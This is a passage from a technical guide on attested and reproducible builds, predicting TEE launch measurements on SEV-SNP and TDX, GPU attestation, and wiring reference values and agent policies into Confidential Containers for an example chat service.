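An attested build gives up on identical bytes. The build runs once, inside a TEE, and the verifier checks the hardware's signed record of it. Timestamps and random keys no longer matter, because nobody has to repeat anything. The design by Hugenroth and colleagues works like this:

1. The host starts a fresh TEE from a public image whose measurements anyone can look up.
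2. Inside it, a small program called the Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a restricted area that the build's own code should not be able to leave.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and reports the commit hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts this value only once, before any of the project's code has run.
4. The project's build steps run in the sandbox, and the sandbox reports the digest of the output.
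5. The Enclave Client requests an attestation report that covers the image's measurements, the commit hash and the output digest.
6. The developer publishes the report with the software, a transparency log records it, and the system destroys the TEE.

The build runs in a sandbox because the TEE protects it only from outside interference, and the launch measurement doesn't change if a build script does something malicious. Without the sandbox, a script could overwrite the recorded commit hash with that of a harmless commit. A sandboxed script can at most report a false output digest, which the verifier would detect by comparing the digest with the file it has.

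*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same gap differently. Its system, built on SEV-SNP, loads small monitoring programs into the VM's kernel to record what happens after startup. For a build, the evidence can include signed logs of the repositories and commits used, tied to the finished software and its list of components.

Hugenroth and colleagues tested their design on software that is hard to reproduce, including five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. None of it needed source code changes. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds. Building the whole set took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes inside the TEE, an increase of 14%. A stricter sandbox, gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the kernel, raised the increase to 62%. This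 extra time is needed once per build, however many clients later check the result.

The verifier now has to trust the hardware and the image that ran the build. The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon both makes the trusted hardware and runs the cloud. That doesn't suit a client who distrusts the cloud host, though the design would also work on AMD's or Intel's processors. A hardware flaw matters somewhat less here than in the inference server, because the build doesn't have to keep secrets and attacks that only read memory leave the record intact. If a flaw lets someone tamper with builds, the developers can revoke the affected ones and rebuild them on patched machines.

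### Kettle step by step

Kettle (Arko and Asad, 2026), an open-source build tool for SEV-SNP and TDX, combines an attested build with the SLSA format. The process begins with a lockfile, which pins every dependency to a version and a digest. Kettle hashes each input, and these hashes become the leaves of a *Merkle tree*. It then hashes them together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. The leaves are in a fixed order (Git information, the lockfile, the dependencies by name, then the compiler and other tools), so anyone with the same inputs gets the same root. Changing one byte of any input changes the root. A supplier can also prove that a particular package went into the build without listing the others, by revealing only the hashes along the path from that package to the root.

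For the chat service, the rest of the build would go as follows:

1. The operator requests a build of commit 4f2a and includes a nonce.
2. The host starts a fresh confidential VM. The processor's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial filesystem, the VM image and Kettle itself.
3. Kettle fetches the inputs, stops if any digest is wrong, runs the project's usual build commands and hashes the output, 91c0.
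4. Kettle writes a SLSA provenance document with the Merkle root, the dependencies, the output digest and the nonce. It uses a canonical form of JSON, so that every verifier hashes exactly the same bytes.
5. Kettle puts the document's SHA-256 digest in the first 32 bytes of report data and the nonce in the remaining 32, and the processor signs the attestation report.

The launch measurement in this report identifies the VM that ran the build. It differs from 7be3, the launch measurement of the VM that will later answer prompts.

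A client, or an auditor on its behalf, then makes three checks. First, the report's signature must trace back to the chip maker's root certificate, its launch measurement must be on the verifier's list of genuine Kettle releases, and the nonce must match. Second, the SHA-256 digest of the provenance document must equal the first 32 bytes of report data. Third, the container's digest must equal the one in the provenance document. The order matters because the verifier can trust the report data only if it can trust the software that filled it in.

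Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which makes Kettle. Several of the defences they describe are planned but not yet built: an inner sandbox, an access policy that restricts even the VM's administrator account, a filter on requests to the kernel, and a kernel-level network cut-off once the inputs have arrived. They write that the cryptographic chain holds without these. That may be true for attacks by the host, but it seems too optimistic for attacks by the code being built. A build script with enough privileges could alter the provenance document before Kettle hashes it, or request an attestation report for a document of its own.

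A dishonest operator could exploit this weakness by submitting a malicious commit whose build script writes a document naming 4f2a. The measurement would be Kettle's, the processor's signature would be genuine, and all three checks would pass. In arguing that Kettle meets SLSA Build level 3, Arko and Asad place its orchestrator in a separate VM, but Kettle still assembles the document in the VM that runs the build. Hugenroth and colleagues' design includes a sandbox to stop this attack, so a client should probably wait for Kettle's version of that sandbox before relying on Kettle for protection against the operator.

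The source identifiers have a smaller weakness because Git identifies commits with SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have made two different files with the same digest. Kettle records the digests of both the commit and its file tree, which makes a forgery harder. Hashing every source file with a newer function would remove this weakness, and Arko and Asad list that as future work.

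### Proving the compilation

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, use a zero-knowledge proof instead of trusted hardware. They run a compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which turns each step of a program's execution into equations and produces a proof that the program was executed correctly. The prover publishes a receipt containing this proof, the digest of the source and the compiled output. The verifier hashes the source, compares the result with the digest in the receipt, and checks the proof against the identity of a compiler that both sides agreed on beforehand. In tests, the check rejected substituted compilers, altered source, altered output and reused receipts.

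The prototype is far too slow for image version 7. For 200 randomly generated C programs, the median compile time was 0.009 seconds normally and 79 seconds with a proof. Checking the proof took 50 seconds, and a verifier who has the source and the compiler could recompile the file more than 5,000 times in that time. Source files of at most 83 kilobytes produced receipts of up to 114 megabytes. The compiler was ChibiCC, an educational project of about 10,000 lines, and the proof covers only the steps up to assembly code, not the later ones that make a runnable program. The method requires no trust in a chip maker, and it may become practical if proofs come to need much less computation.

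### Who built the builder?

The client trusts the record for 91c0 because a known builder image produced it, but somebody also built that image. A second attested build could document how it was built, but the client would then have to trust the image that ran the second build. However many attested builds the chain includes, the first builder image has no attested record of its own build.

A reproducible builder image ends the series of builders that need checking, because verifying it doesn't depend on an earlier builder's record. A verifier rebuilds the image from published source, computes the launch measurement it should have, and compares that with the measurement in the attestation report. This is much less work than making everything reproducible. One team makes one image reproducible for each builder release, and every project that uses the builder benefits, even if its own software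 never compiles to the same bytes twice.

Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image reproducible, and Arko and Asad report that Kettle's releases and VM images already are. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which adapts the idea to private source code, also allows a builder whose binaries are public but not necessarily reproducible. This is weaker, since an auditor would have to look for a backdoor in compiled code.

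Rebuilding a binary from source doesn't rule out a compromised compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a chosen program and into any new copy of itself, even when the compiler's source is clean. If every rebuilder uses that compiler, they will all get the same compromised bytes, and the digests will match. One response that Hugenroth and colleagues discuss is David Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, which compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncompromised and deterministic, the final output should match its binary byte for byte.

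The other response, bootstrapping, starts from a very small precompiled program and builds each tool from source until it reaches a modern compiler. Kettle uses StageX, a Linux distribution that Turnkey's *reproducible builds made easy* describes as fully bootstrapped, with several parties signing its packages. Bootstrapping still requires trusting the starting program and the machine it runs on, but a program that small is far easier to inspect than a modern compiler.

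Reproducible and attested builds also work well together. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several chip makers. If all the digests match, a client is protected as long as at least one maker is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. For the chat service, the kernel and the builder image are good candidates, since many people use them and could share the work of checking. The operator could use an attested build for parts that are hard to reproduce. Neither method helps with a component that arrives only as a binary, because the build record can include its digest but not its source.

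## Predicting the launch measurement of an image

The provenance for VM image version 7 identifies the image by its file digest, but the attestation report contains the measurement 7be3, which the processor computed over the VM's memory. In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, Imamura (2026) describes the connection with two functions. A build β turns source code *e* into an artifact β(*e*), and a measurement function μ turns the artifact into the value in the report, so the reference value is μ(β(*e*)). A verifier can repeat β only if the build is reproducible. Otherwise, it can take the artifact from an attested build and compute only μ, whose rules AMD and Intel publish.

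For a confidential VM, μ depends on the image, the virtual firmware and, on AMD's processors, the number of CPUs. Anyone who has these inputs can calculate 7be3 before any machine starts image version 7.

### The extend rule

The measurement starts at zero, and the processor adds one item at a time:

```
new = H(old || item digest)
```

H is a hash function (SHA-384 on both AMD and Intel), and || joins two values end to end. Suppose the host loads three items for the chat service: the firmware, a list of hashes of the files that the firmware will boot, and the starting state of the VM's CPUs. With invented digests, the calculation is:

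```
start                                           0000
firmware (a3d8)            H(0000 || a3d8)  =   52c6
list of hashes (6e17)      H(52c6 || 6e17)  =   90bf
CPU state (c245)           H(90bf || c245)  =   7be3
```

Now the host changes one option on the kernel's command line from `mitigations=auto` to `mitigations=off`, which turns off the kernel's defences against processor flaws. The kernel file stays the same, but the command line has a new hash, and this gives the list a new digest, 1f9b:

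```
firmware (a3d8)            H(0000 || a3d8)  =   52c6
list of hashes (1f9b)      H(52c6 || 1f9b)  =   48d0
CPU state (c245)           H(48d0 || c245)  =   e59a
```

The client expects 7be3 and rejects e59a. Arko and Asad point out that a command-line option can change security features, mount options or the first program to run without altering the kernel image.

The order of the items also affects the result, and nobody can undo a step. A host that had loaded something malicious would need to find a later item that brought the result back to 7be3, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

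### SEV-SNP: one digest for everything

In AMD's specification for SEV-SNP, the items are 4 KB memory pages. The host passes them to firmware on a separate security processor inside the chip, which updates the launch measurement for each one:

```
new = SHA-384(old || SHA-384(contents) || length, type, permissions || address)
```

The length is that of the hashed record itself. Because the record includes the address, the host can't load the right pages in the wrong places without changing the measurement. A 4 MB virtual firmware file takes 1,024 of these steps, one for each 4 KB page. If the host uses 2 MB pages, the security processor measures each as a series of 4 KB pages, so page size doesn't affect the result.

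Each virtual CPU also has a page with its starting register values, including the address of its first instruction. The security processor measures these pages because a host that could change them could start a CPU at the wrong address. Since each virtual CPU adds a page, the same image has a different measurement on a VM with 16 virtual CPUs than on one with 32.

For a few kinds of page, the security processor records the type and address but puts zeros where the hash of the contents would go. One kind is the "unmeasured" page. A host can't hide extra code by adding such a page, because its type and address still change the launch measurement. Another kind is the CPUID page, where the host describes the processor's features to the guest. A false description could leave the guest insecure, so the security processor checks the values, but only those in the standard and extended ranges.

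The launch measurement also excludes the guest policy, a set of rules that the host supplies at launch. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* explains that if the policy allows debugging, a hypervisor can use AMD's debug commands to access the guest's memory. The policy has its own field in the attestation report. A client that compared only 7be3 could send a prompt to a VM that runs the right software but allows debugging.

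#### Measured direct boot

The virtual firmware is in memory at launch, but the kernel is often loaded later. KVM Forum's *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* describes how a host could exploit this on an earlier version of SEV. The host starts the VM with genuine firmware and a malicious kernel. The processor measures the firmware, and the VM's owner sees the expected value and approves the launch. The firmware then fetches the malicious kernel from the host and runs it.

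The fix, *measured direct boot*, is why the example includes a list of hashes. In Murik's patches, the firmware reserves an area for the hashes of the kernel, the initial filesystem and the command line. QEMU writes the hashes there before launch, so the processor measures them along with the firmware. When the files arrive, the firmware hashes them and boots only if the hashes match. On SEV-SNP, which measures whole pages, QEMU's *i386/sev* fills the rest of the page with zeros so that the measurement is predictable.

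If a host supplies a malicious kernel with the genuine kernel's hashes, the firmware's check fails. If it supplies the malicious kernel's own hashes, the launch measurement changes. The host could also replace the firmware with a version that skips the check. This changes the measurement too, but the client can detect the replacement only if it knows which firmware is good.

The firmware must also be stateless. QEMU's documentation warns that the processor doesn't measure the NVRAM area, where ordinary firmware keeps its settings, so firmware that reads settings from there is not secure.

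Some hosting companies simplify the inputs with a *unified kernel image*, a single file containing the kernel, the initial filesystem and the command line. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* describes this setup and suggests calculating the expected measurement independently, in a trusted environment.

The usual tool for the calculation is virtee's *sev-snp-measure*. For the chat service, the command could be:

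```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 16 --vcpu-type EPYC-v4 \
  --ovmf firmware.fd --kernel kernel-7 --initrd initrd-7 \
  --append "roothash=d70f mitigations=auto"
```

The output should be 7be3. The tool needs the CPU type because a virtual CPU's starting registers identify its model. It also has options for the hypervisor and for CPU feature flags, so a change on the host can alter the measurement even if the operator's files stay the same. Verda, a cloud provider, publishes a script that runs this tool and compares the output with the value in the attestation report.

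### TDX: five registers and a log

Intel's TDX specification divides the evidence between a launch measurement, called MRTD, and four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. The TDX module, Intel's software layer between the host and the guest, computes MRTD while the host builds the VM. It adds the address of each page to the measurement, then the contents in 256-byte pieces. The host can leave the contents of pages that the guest will wipe out of the measurement. MRTD depends on the full sequence of steps, so a calculation has to follow the hypervisor's order. MRTD can no longer change once the host finalizes the build.

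The runtime registers start at zero, and software inside the VM extends them with the rule from the example. The usual assignment is:

| Register | Who updates it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The TDX module | Firmware code |
| RTMR0 | The firmware | Firmware settings and the host's description of the virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | The firmware | The boot loader, disk layout and boot settings |
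| RTMR2 | The boot loader and operating system | The kernel, initial filesystem, command line and sometimes applications |
| RTMR3 | Any software the operator chooses | Special uses |

The verifier has to check MRTD first, because malicious firmware could load its own kernel but extend the registers with the digests of the genuine one, making the registers look correct. Once the verifier recognizes the firmware, it can trust what the firmware recorded about the next component, and so on up the table. As on SEV-SNP, debug permission is in a separate field, the VM's attributes, which the verifier also has to check.

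A register value alone doesn't show which items went into it, so the VM also supplies an *event log*, which lists the items in order with their digests. The log can come from an untrusted source because the verifier starts from zero, repeats every extend step and compares the result with the signed register. If an attacker has removed, changed or reordered a digest, the two values won't match. The descriptions beside the digests generally aren't protected this way, so the verifier should look up each digest among its own reference values rather than trust a description such as "kernel, version 7".

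Some registers have no single correct value, so a verifier needs the log to check them. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes software that extends RTMR3 with a hash of the application's configuration, a link to a key service and an identifier for the VM. The identifier makes RTMR3 different on each VM, but a verifier can still replay the log, accept any identifier and require the right configuration. Logs also help explain a mismatch like the one Wilde and colleagues found in Secret Network's TDX version, because comparing the logs of the released and rebuilt versions would show which entries differ.

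### Covering a large disk with one hash

The kernel and the initial filesystem are small enough to hash completely at boot. The root filesystem might be several gigabytes, so hashing all of it would delay every start. *dm-verity*, a feature of the Linux kernel, uses a Merkle tree to check each part of a disk when a program reads it.

An 8 GB disk divided into 4 KB blocks has 2,097,152 blocks. The build process hashes each one with SHA-256. A 4 KB block can hold 128 of these 32-byte hashes, so they fill 16,384 hash blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 128 blocks, and the hashes of those 128 fill one. The hash of that last block is the *root hash*, d70f in this example. When a program reads a disk block, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against the stored hashes at each level up to d70f, which takes at most three more hashes. If any hash doesn't match, the read fails. The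 hash blocks take up less than 1% of the disk's size.

The command line in the example includes `roothash=d70f`. Changing one byte on the disk changes the root hash, then the command line, then the list of hashes and then the launch measurement. The root hash works only if the initial filesystem and the kernel enforce it, and the measurement covers both. The disk has to be read-only, so the service keeps temporary files elsewhere.

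This is also how 7be3 covers the model server. A configuration file on the disk specifies by digest that the VM runs container 91c0, and an operator would have to change that file to run another container. Model weights can have their own verity disk, with its root hash in the same configuration. The hash identifies the weights exactly, so they don't have to be published.

The verifier can now connect the two halves of the chain:

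1. Check the provenance for image version 7, and confirm that the image file has the digest it lists.
2. Calculate the root hash of the disk inside the image, and confirm that it is the d70f on the command line.
3. Calculate the launch measurement from the firmware, the boot files, the command line and the number of CPUs.
4. Compare the result with the 7be3 in the attestation report.

The launch measurement does not cover code that programs generate, or settings that they fetch, after launch.

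### What a virtual TPM adds

An ordinary VM boots from its disk rather than through measured direct boot. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement then covers the firmware but not the kernel, and the processor has no runtime registers to record what loads after the firmware. Cloud providers often use a virtual TPM to record it instead. A TPM is a security chip that can sign the values of its registers, called PCRs, which work much like Intel's runtime registers. A virtual TPM does the same in software.

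The client has to trust whoever runs that software. *Move fast, make shit*, by Google engineer deeglaze, describes a Google attestation service for VMs on the older SEV technology. The host provides the virtual TPM, and a key issued by Google signs the TPM's measurements, so the service trusts the host, and a dishonest host could report any boot sequence.

On Google's TDX machines, the software that Phala describes collects both a TDX report and a statement signed by Google's virtual TPM, whose certificate Google issues. The statement includes a hash of the TDX report, which Phala says ensures that both come from the same VM. That seems too strong, because the software requesting the statement chooses which hash to include. An attacker with two VMs could take the TDX report from one and have the other's virtual TPM sign its hash. The damage would be limited, since Phala relies mainly on the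 TDX registers to identify the application, but a verifier that relied on the TPM alone for the boot sequence could accept the wrong VM.

A safer design runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM. SEV-SNP divides a guest into privilege levels, and a small module such as the open-source COCONUT-SVSM can run a virtual TPM at the highest level, where the guest's operating system can't alter it. The launch measurement covers the module. The client needs more source code reviewed, but it doesn't have to trust the cloud provider's TPM.

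### Why there are 24 correct values

So far, 7be3 has been the only correct value, but a real service on SEV-SNP would have many. Suppose the cloud provider is gradually updating its machines and has three firmware versions in use. The operator is replacing image version 6 with version 7, so both are running. The service uses machines with 8, 16, 32 and 64 virtual CPUs. Every combination has its own launch measurement:

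3 firmware versions × 2 images × 4 machine sizes = 24 reference values

The value 7be3 belongs to only one of these combinations, for example version 7 with the newest firmware on 16 CPUs. The hosting company VPSBG warns its customers that otherwise identical VMs have different measurements if their CPU counts differ. A second CPU model would double the total to 48. If version 6 had a security flaw, the verifier would have to remove 12 values. If it missed one, a host could keep running the flawed image on that combination of firmware and machine size.

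TDX needs only three values for MRTD in this example, because Intel excludes the pages that hold virtual CPU state and the kernel is measured into the runtime registers. But machine size can still affect RTMR0 through the description of the virtual hardware, so the verifier needs either more values for that register or the event log.

An operator should calculate each expected launch measurement from files with known origins. If the operator instead started one machine of each kind and copied the values it reported, whatever the host happened to load would become the expected software. Arko and Asad recommend labelling each value with the release, the processor platform and the minimum firmware level, so that a client can apply a rule such as "this release or later" without handling each hash separately.

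AMD and Intel also let clients rely on a signature. On SEV-SNP, the operator can sign a small *ID block* containing the expected launch measurement, and the security processor does not finish the launch if the actual measurement differs. The host decides whether to include the block, so the client must look for the operator's key in the attestation report. Newer versions of TDX can report who signed the VM's software, along with a security version number. Either approach lets a client check one key instead of 24 values. But the holder of that key can sign any image, so a client that distrusts the operator loses most of the protection the chain is meant to provide.

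Storing the values inside the images doesn't work in general. If the chat service had a gateway VM and a model VM that checked each other, adding the model VM's measurement to the gateway's code would change the gateway's measurement. The operator would then have to update the model VM, which would change its measurement, and so on forever. Imamura avoids this by giving each program a way to reconstruct the other's source code, rebuild it and calculate its measurement. In the prototype, this took about 100 times as long as hashing the source, and the gap would be wider for larger programs. For most services, it is simpler to keep the values outside the images.

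### When the cloud provider supplies the firmware

The operator needs the three firmware files to calculate all 24 values, but it is harder to establish what the firmware does. The firmware enforces measured direct boot, so malicious firmware could leave the genuine hashes in memory, skip the check against them and start another kernel. If the client accepted that firmware's measurement, it could not rely on the rest of the chain.

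According to deeglaze, every cloud provider supplies its own virtual firmware unless the customer rents a whole physical server. The provider also decides when to update it. On Google's cloud, a VM can receive new firmware when it restarts, which changes the launch measurement without any action by the operator.

The easiest option is an *endorsement*, in which the provider signs a statement that a measurement belongs to its firmware. This stops an outsider from substituting other firmware, but it doesn't stop the cloud provider, which the client also distrusts. An endorsement is more useful if the provider has to publish it, because others could then notice a special version made for one customer. deeglaze suggests publishing each signed binary at least two weeks before using it, so that researchers can compare it with the previous one.

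The provider could also publish the source. AWS does this with a reproducible build, although deeglaze considers it poorly maintained because it derives from a 2022 release of EDK2, the project that includes OVMF. VPSBG gives its customers instructions for rebuilding its firmware. This is harder for larger providers. They may learn of a security flaw under an embargo that lets them install the fix but not publish its source until an agreed date. Until then, a client must either accept firmware without source or reject the patched machines. Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce the binary. Google builds its firmware with an internal compiler kept close to the latest development version, and the older compiler in a Linux distribution doesn't produce the same bytes. In such cases, deeglaze thinks customers should at least demand the source and a signed build record that ties it to the binary.

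Even when the source is public, the verifier has to know which options the provider chose. Documentation for OVMF in a repository hosted by QEMU lists two configurations for TDX. Config-A adds TDX support to the ordinary firmware and explicitly leaves the host in the trusted computing base. If the provider chose Config-A, the client would therefore have to trust the host even if the verifier could reproduce the firmware exactly.

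The third way is for customers to bring their own firmware. The operator could then build it from reviewed source, calculate its measurement and decide when to upgrade. deeglaze reports that Microsoft's Azure tested this privately but dropped it because too few customers wanted to maintain firmware. Firmware is also hard to debug without seeing the hypervisor it runs on. deeglaze estimates that a provider would need to spend at least $20 million to build a proper system for customer-supplied firmware and $1 million a year to maintain it.

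For the chat service, a cloud with reproducible firmware seems the best practical choice. An operator that has to use a cloud offering only endorsements should tell clients that the chain from source code doesn't reach the firmware.

### The GPU's separate evidence

The launch measurement covers the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the VM, because the driver is on the verity disk, but not the software inside the GPU. An NVIDIA GPU that supports confidential computing produces its own signed report with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the signature traces back to NVIDIA's root certificate.

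NVIDIA supplies the reference values in signed files called *reference integrity manifests*. One manifest covers the firmware stored on the GPU, and another covers the driver version, because the driver loads more firmware into the GPU when the driver starts. The verifier finds the manifests for the reported versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values.

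A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released for those versions. It doesn't connect the firmware to source code, because NVIDIA distributes the firmware as a binary. The client has to trust NVIDIA for that connection.

The two reports also have to describe the same machine. If the client just received one report from the CPU and one from a GPU, the host could supply the GPU report from an honest GPU in another machine. It is better for software inside the VM to check the GPU it is using, over an encrypted connection, and to stop if the check fails. The launch measurement covers that software, so a client that recognizes 7be3 can rely on the software to make the check. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes verifying both the CPU and the GPU before releasing any secret to the VM. If the secret is the key to the model's weights, a machine with an unverified GPU can't load the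 model.

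## Passing reference values to Confidential Containers

In the setup so far, the disk of VM image version 7 specifies container 91c0, so the launch measurement 7be3 covers the model server. Many companies run their containers under Kubernetes instead. Confidential Containers puts each *pod*, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together, in its own confidential VM. The VM image is generic, so its launch measurement can't identify the model server. A verifier needs a second expected value for the model server, and somebody has to supply both values.

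### One VM for each pod

Confidential Containers' *Documentation* presents the pod as a compromise between protecting a whole worker machine and protecting each container separately. A TEE around the whole machine would add Kubernetes' node software to the trusted computing base, while a TEE around each container would send traffic between cooperating containers outside the protected memory. With one VM per pod, the model server and its helper programs can share a network inside the TEE.

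Kata Containers normally downloads container images on the host and passes the files to the VM, so the host could read or change them. Confidential Containers downloads and unpacks images inside the VM instead. The host still needs the passwords for private registries to fetch an image's metadata, and the project recommends encrypting private images until it fixes this.

The hardware measurement covers the VM's firmware, kernel, command line and root filesystem, but not the containers, which are added later. Suppose the chat service moves to Confidential Containers, with image version 7 as the generic VM image and 7be3 as its launch measurement. Another customer's pod on the same kind of VM would also report 7be3, even if it ran a program that published every prompt. The documentation warns of "evidence factory" attacks, in which someone uses their own pod to produce a genuine attestation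 report that can be mistaken for another workload's.

### How Trustee releases a key

Trustee, the project's verifier, also stores secrets and releases them to VMs that pass its checks. If the operator encrypts the model's weights and gives Trustee the key, the release goes like this:

1. The model server requests the key from the Confidential Data Hub, a program in the VM that handles secrets.
2. The Attestation Agent, also in the VM, contacts Trustee's Key Broker Service (KBS), which sends back a fresh challenge.
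3. The Attestation Agent collects the GPU's evidence, includes its hash in the report data of the CPU's attestation report, and sends both to the KBS.
4. The KBS passes them to the Attestation Service, which checks the chip makers' signatures and extracts the measurements.
5. The Attestation Service gets the expected values from the Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS). An *attestation policy* compares the two sets, and the result is a token that rates each device.
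6. The KBS applies a *resource policy* to the token. If the policy allows this VM to have this key, the KBS sends the key in encrypted form.

The hash in step 3 prevents the host from replacing the GPU's evidence on the way, but the verifier still relies on the measured software in the VM to check the right GPU.

The best rating in the token, "affirming", means that the measurements match, but Trustee's default resource policy doesn't require it. According to the documentation, the default releases secrets to any real TEE, whatever software it runs. NVIDIA describes the default as denying clients without valid TEE evidence, which is accurate but could make the policy sound stricter than it is. Entering 7be3 in RVPS therefore protects nothing until the operator also sets a resource policy that requires an affirming result.

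A pod contacts Trustee only when it needs a secret. If the chat service used a public model, an administrator could download the weights and start a modified copy that answers prompts without passing any check. Key release works well for a model owner, who can withhold the weights. It helps a user only if an impostor could not run the service, or pass for it, without the key.

### From provenance to RVPS

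Confidential Containers designed its Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS) to turn provenance into reference values. The project's older guide, *Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS)*, describes a service that receives provenance, verifies it and extracts the values. *Attestation and Verification*, a slide deck from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, lists support for in-toto and SLSA among RVPS's features.

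RVPS takes messages with three fields. For the chat service, one could be:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "type": "sample",
  "payload": "(base64 text)"
}
```

The decoded payload here could be `{"launch_measurement": ["7be3"]}`, where `launch_measurement` is an invented name. The older guide calls the third field `provenance`. The current guide, Confidential Containers' *Reference Values*, calls it `payload`, and the example there lists only names and values, with no source, builder or signature.

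The `type` field selects an *extractor*, the module that interprets the payload. Confidential Containers documents three:

| Extractor | What it reads | Does it check signatures? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A plain list of values | No |
| SWID | Reference integrity manifests, tested with NVIDIA's for GPU firmware | No |
| In-toto | In-toto provenance | Yes, but RVPS includes this extractor only if someone turns on an optional feature |

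An operator who loads an NVIDIA manifest therefore has to check NVIDIA's signature first. Values from these manifests expire after 12 months by default, which eventually removes forgotten ones. This is much too slow for firmware with a known security flaw, so the operator has to remove that firmware's values by hand.

The in-toto extractor doesn't complete the path either, because provenance lists file digests rather than launch measurements. Somebody still has to run a tool such as sev-snp-measure and enter the result.

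The project lets operators enter reference values from the command line with either the KBS client, which requires the administrator's private key, or the RVPS tool, which connects directly to RVPS without that key. Since RVPS accepts unsigned sample messages by default, the operator should restrict who can reach it over the network. Otherwise, an intruder could add the measurement of a malicious image to the reference values.

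### What still depends on a person

Most of the path between a build and RVPS is still manual or depends on a vendor:

| Step | How it happens today |
|---|---|
| Record how the VM's components were built | Automatic for some of them |
| Check those records while assembling the VM image | By script, if the operator turns it on |
| Calculate the expected launch measurement | By the vendor, or by the operator with a separate tool |
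| Enter it in RVPS | Usually by the operator |
| Compare it with the attestation report | Automatic |
| Check the provenance of container 91c0 | By the operator or an auditor, outside Trustee |
| Add 91c0 to the pod's policy | By a tool, from the pod's Kubernetes description |

Red Hat sells a version of Confidential Containers for OpenShift, and its issue tracker shows that some of the automation is recent. Red Hat's *Provide reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation* notes that the build pipeline did not calculate the expected value for the initial filesystem or publish it to RVPS. Red Hat marked the work of adding these steps as done for release 1.12. In Red Hat's *Update Kbs article for reference values*, an engineer describes a script that downloads the VM image and extracts the reference values from it. The script saves manual entry, but the provenance check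 has to come before it.

Installation methods also differ in how they supply the reference values. In Red Hat's instructions for Azure, the administrator creates an empty list of reference values and fills it in later. Red Hat's *Configure* describes a newer method in which the installation software generates the configuration object that holds the list. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for serving models, relies on an RVPS that already contains the CPU measurements.

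For GPUs, Trustee can use NVIDIA's online attestation service, which maintains the firmware reference values. The operator then doesn't have to load manifests, but has to trust NVIDIA's attestation results as well as its hardware. Red Hat's *Discover* lists GPU attestation as a preview feature and doesn't recommend it for production.

### Binding container 91c0 to the report

In Confidential Containers, the host still sends commands to the VM, for example to create a container or run a program in it. The Kata agent, a program inside the VM, carries them out. An *agent policy* tells it which commands to accept. For the chat service, a simplified policy could be:

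```
package agent_policy
import rego.v1

# Keep the host out of the running container
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default ReadStreamRequest := false
default SetPolicyRequest := false

# Allow routine management
default CreateSandboxRequest := true
default StartContainerRequest := true
default DestroySandboxRequest := true

# Create a container only from image 91c0
default CreateContainerRequest := false
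CreateContainerRequest if {
    count(input.storages) == 1
    input.storages[0].source == "registry.example/model-server@sha256:91c0"
}
```

If the host requests a container from any other image, the agent refuses. The `count` line makes this policy stricter than the example in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, which accepts a request if any one of its storage entries matches. Under that example, a host could list the approved image and attach something else as well.

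Even the stricter policy checks the image but not the command that runs in it, so a host could start 91c0 with a shell instead of the model server. Kata's *genpolicy* tool reads the pod's Kubernetes description and writes a much longer policy that also covers commands, environment variables and mounts. According to slides from FOSDEM, a policy should reject every command by default and allow only those the pod needs, but Kubernetes sets some environment variables that nobody can predict.

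Generated policies also have limits. Edgeless Systems, which makes a related product called Contrast, lists several. The host can start containers in any order or leave some out, it can omit environment variables, and the policy doesn't check the contents of volumes other than a container's root volume. If the chat service had a separate container that removed personal data from logs, the host could leave it out, so the model server shouldn't process requests until that container responds.

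#### How the policy reaches the hardware report

The agent policy is specific to one application, so it can't be part of the generic VM image. The operator puts it in *initdata*, a configuration file that also contains settings such as Trustee's address. The host passes the file to the VM at launch, and the file's hash, b853 in this example, goes into a field of the attestation report. This field is HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID on TDX. Red Hat gives their sizes as 32 and 48 bytes, the lengths of a SHA-256 and a SHA-384 hash. Software in the VM hashes the file it received and stops the pod from starting if the result differs from the field. On clouds that use a virtual TPM, the Attestation Agent instead extends PCR 8 with the hash after launch.

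kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes this hash as part of the launch measurement. But both Confidential Containers and Edgeless Systems describe a separate field, and the difference is important for a verifier. If the operator replaces the policy, the field changes but 7be3 stays the same.

The host also chooses what to put in the field. A malicious administrator could write initdata that allows any command, calculate its hash and start the VM with both. The check inside the VM would pass because the file's hash would match the field. The administrator could then open a shell in the container and read prompts. In a similar example from kvant.cloud, Trustee withholds its secrets after an administrator edits the initdata. This works only if one of Trustee's policies requires the hash b853. For the chat service, the resource policy should require both an affirming result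 and this hash.

The complete path to the model server now has two branches. One runs from the build of image version 7 to 7be3. The other runs from the provenance that names commit 4f2a to container 91c0, then to the agent policy, and then to b853. The attestation report contains both 7be3 and b853. A verifier also needs the initdata file, because b853 alone doesn't show which containers the policy admits.

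#### What a permissive policy allows

If the operator supplies no policy, the pod uses the default one. In Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, an engineer asks for the documentation to call this default "permissive" and for its example to refuse three commands. kvant.cloud explains the danger of each:

- `ExecProcessRequest` lets the host run a program inside a container, as `kubectl exec` does.
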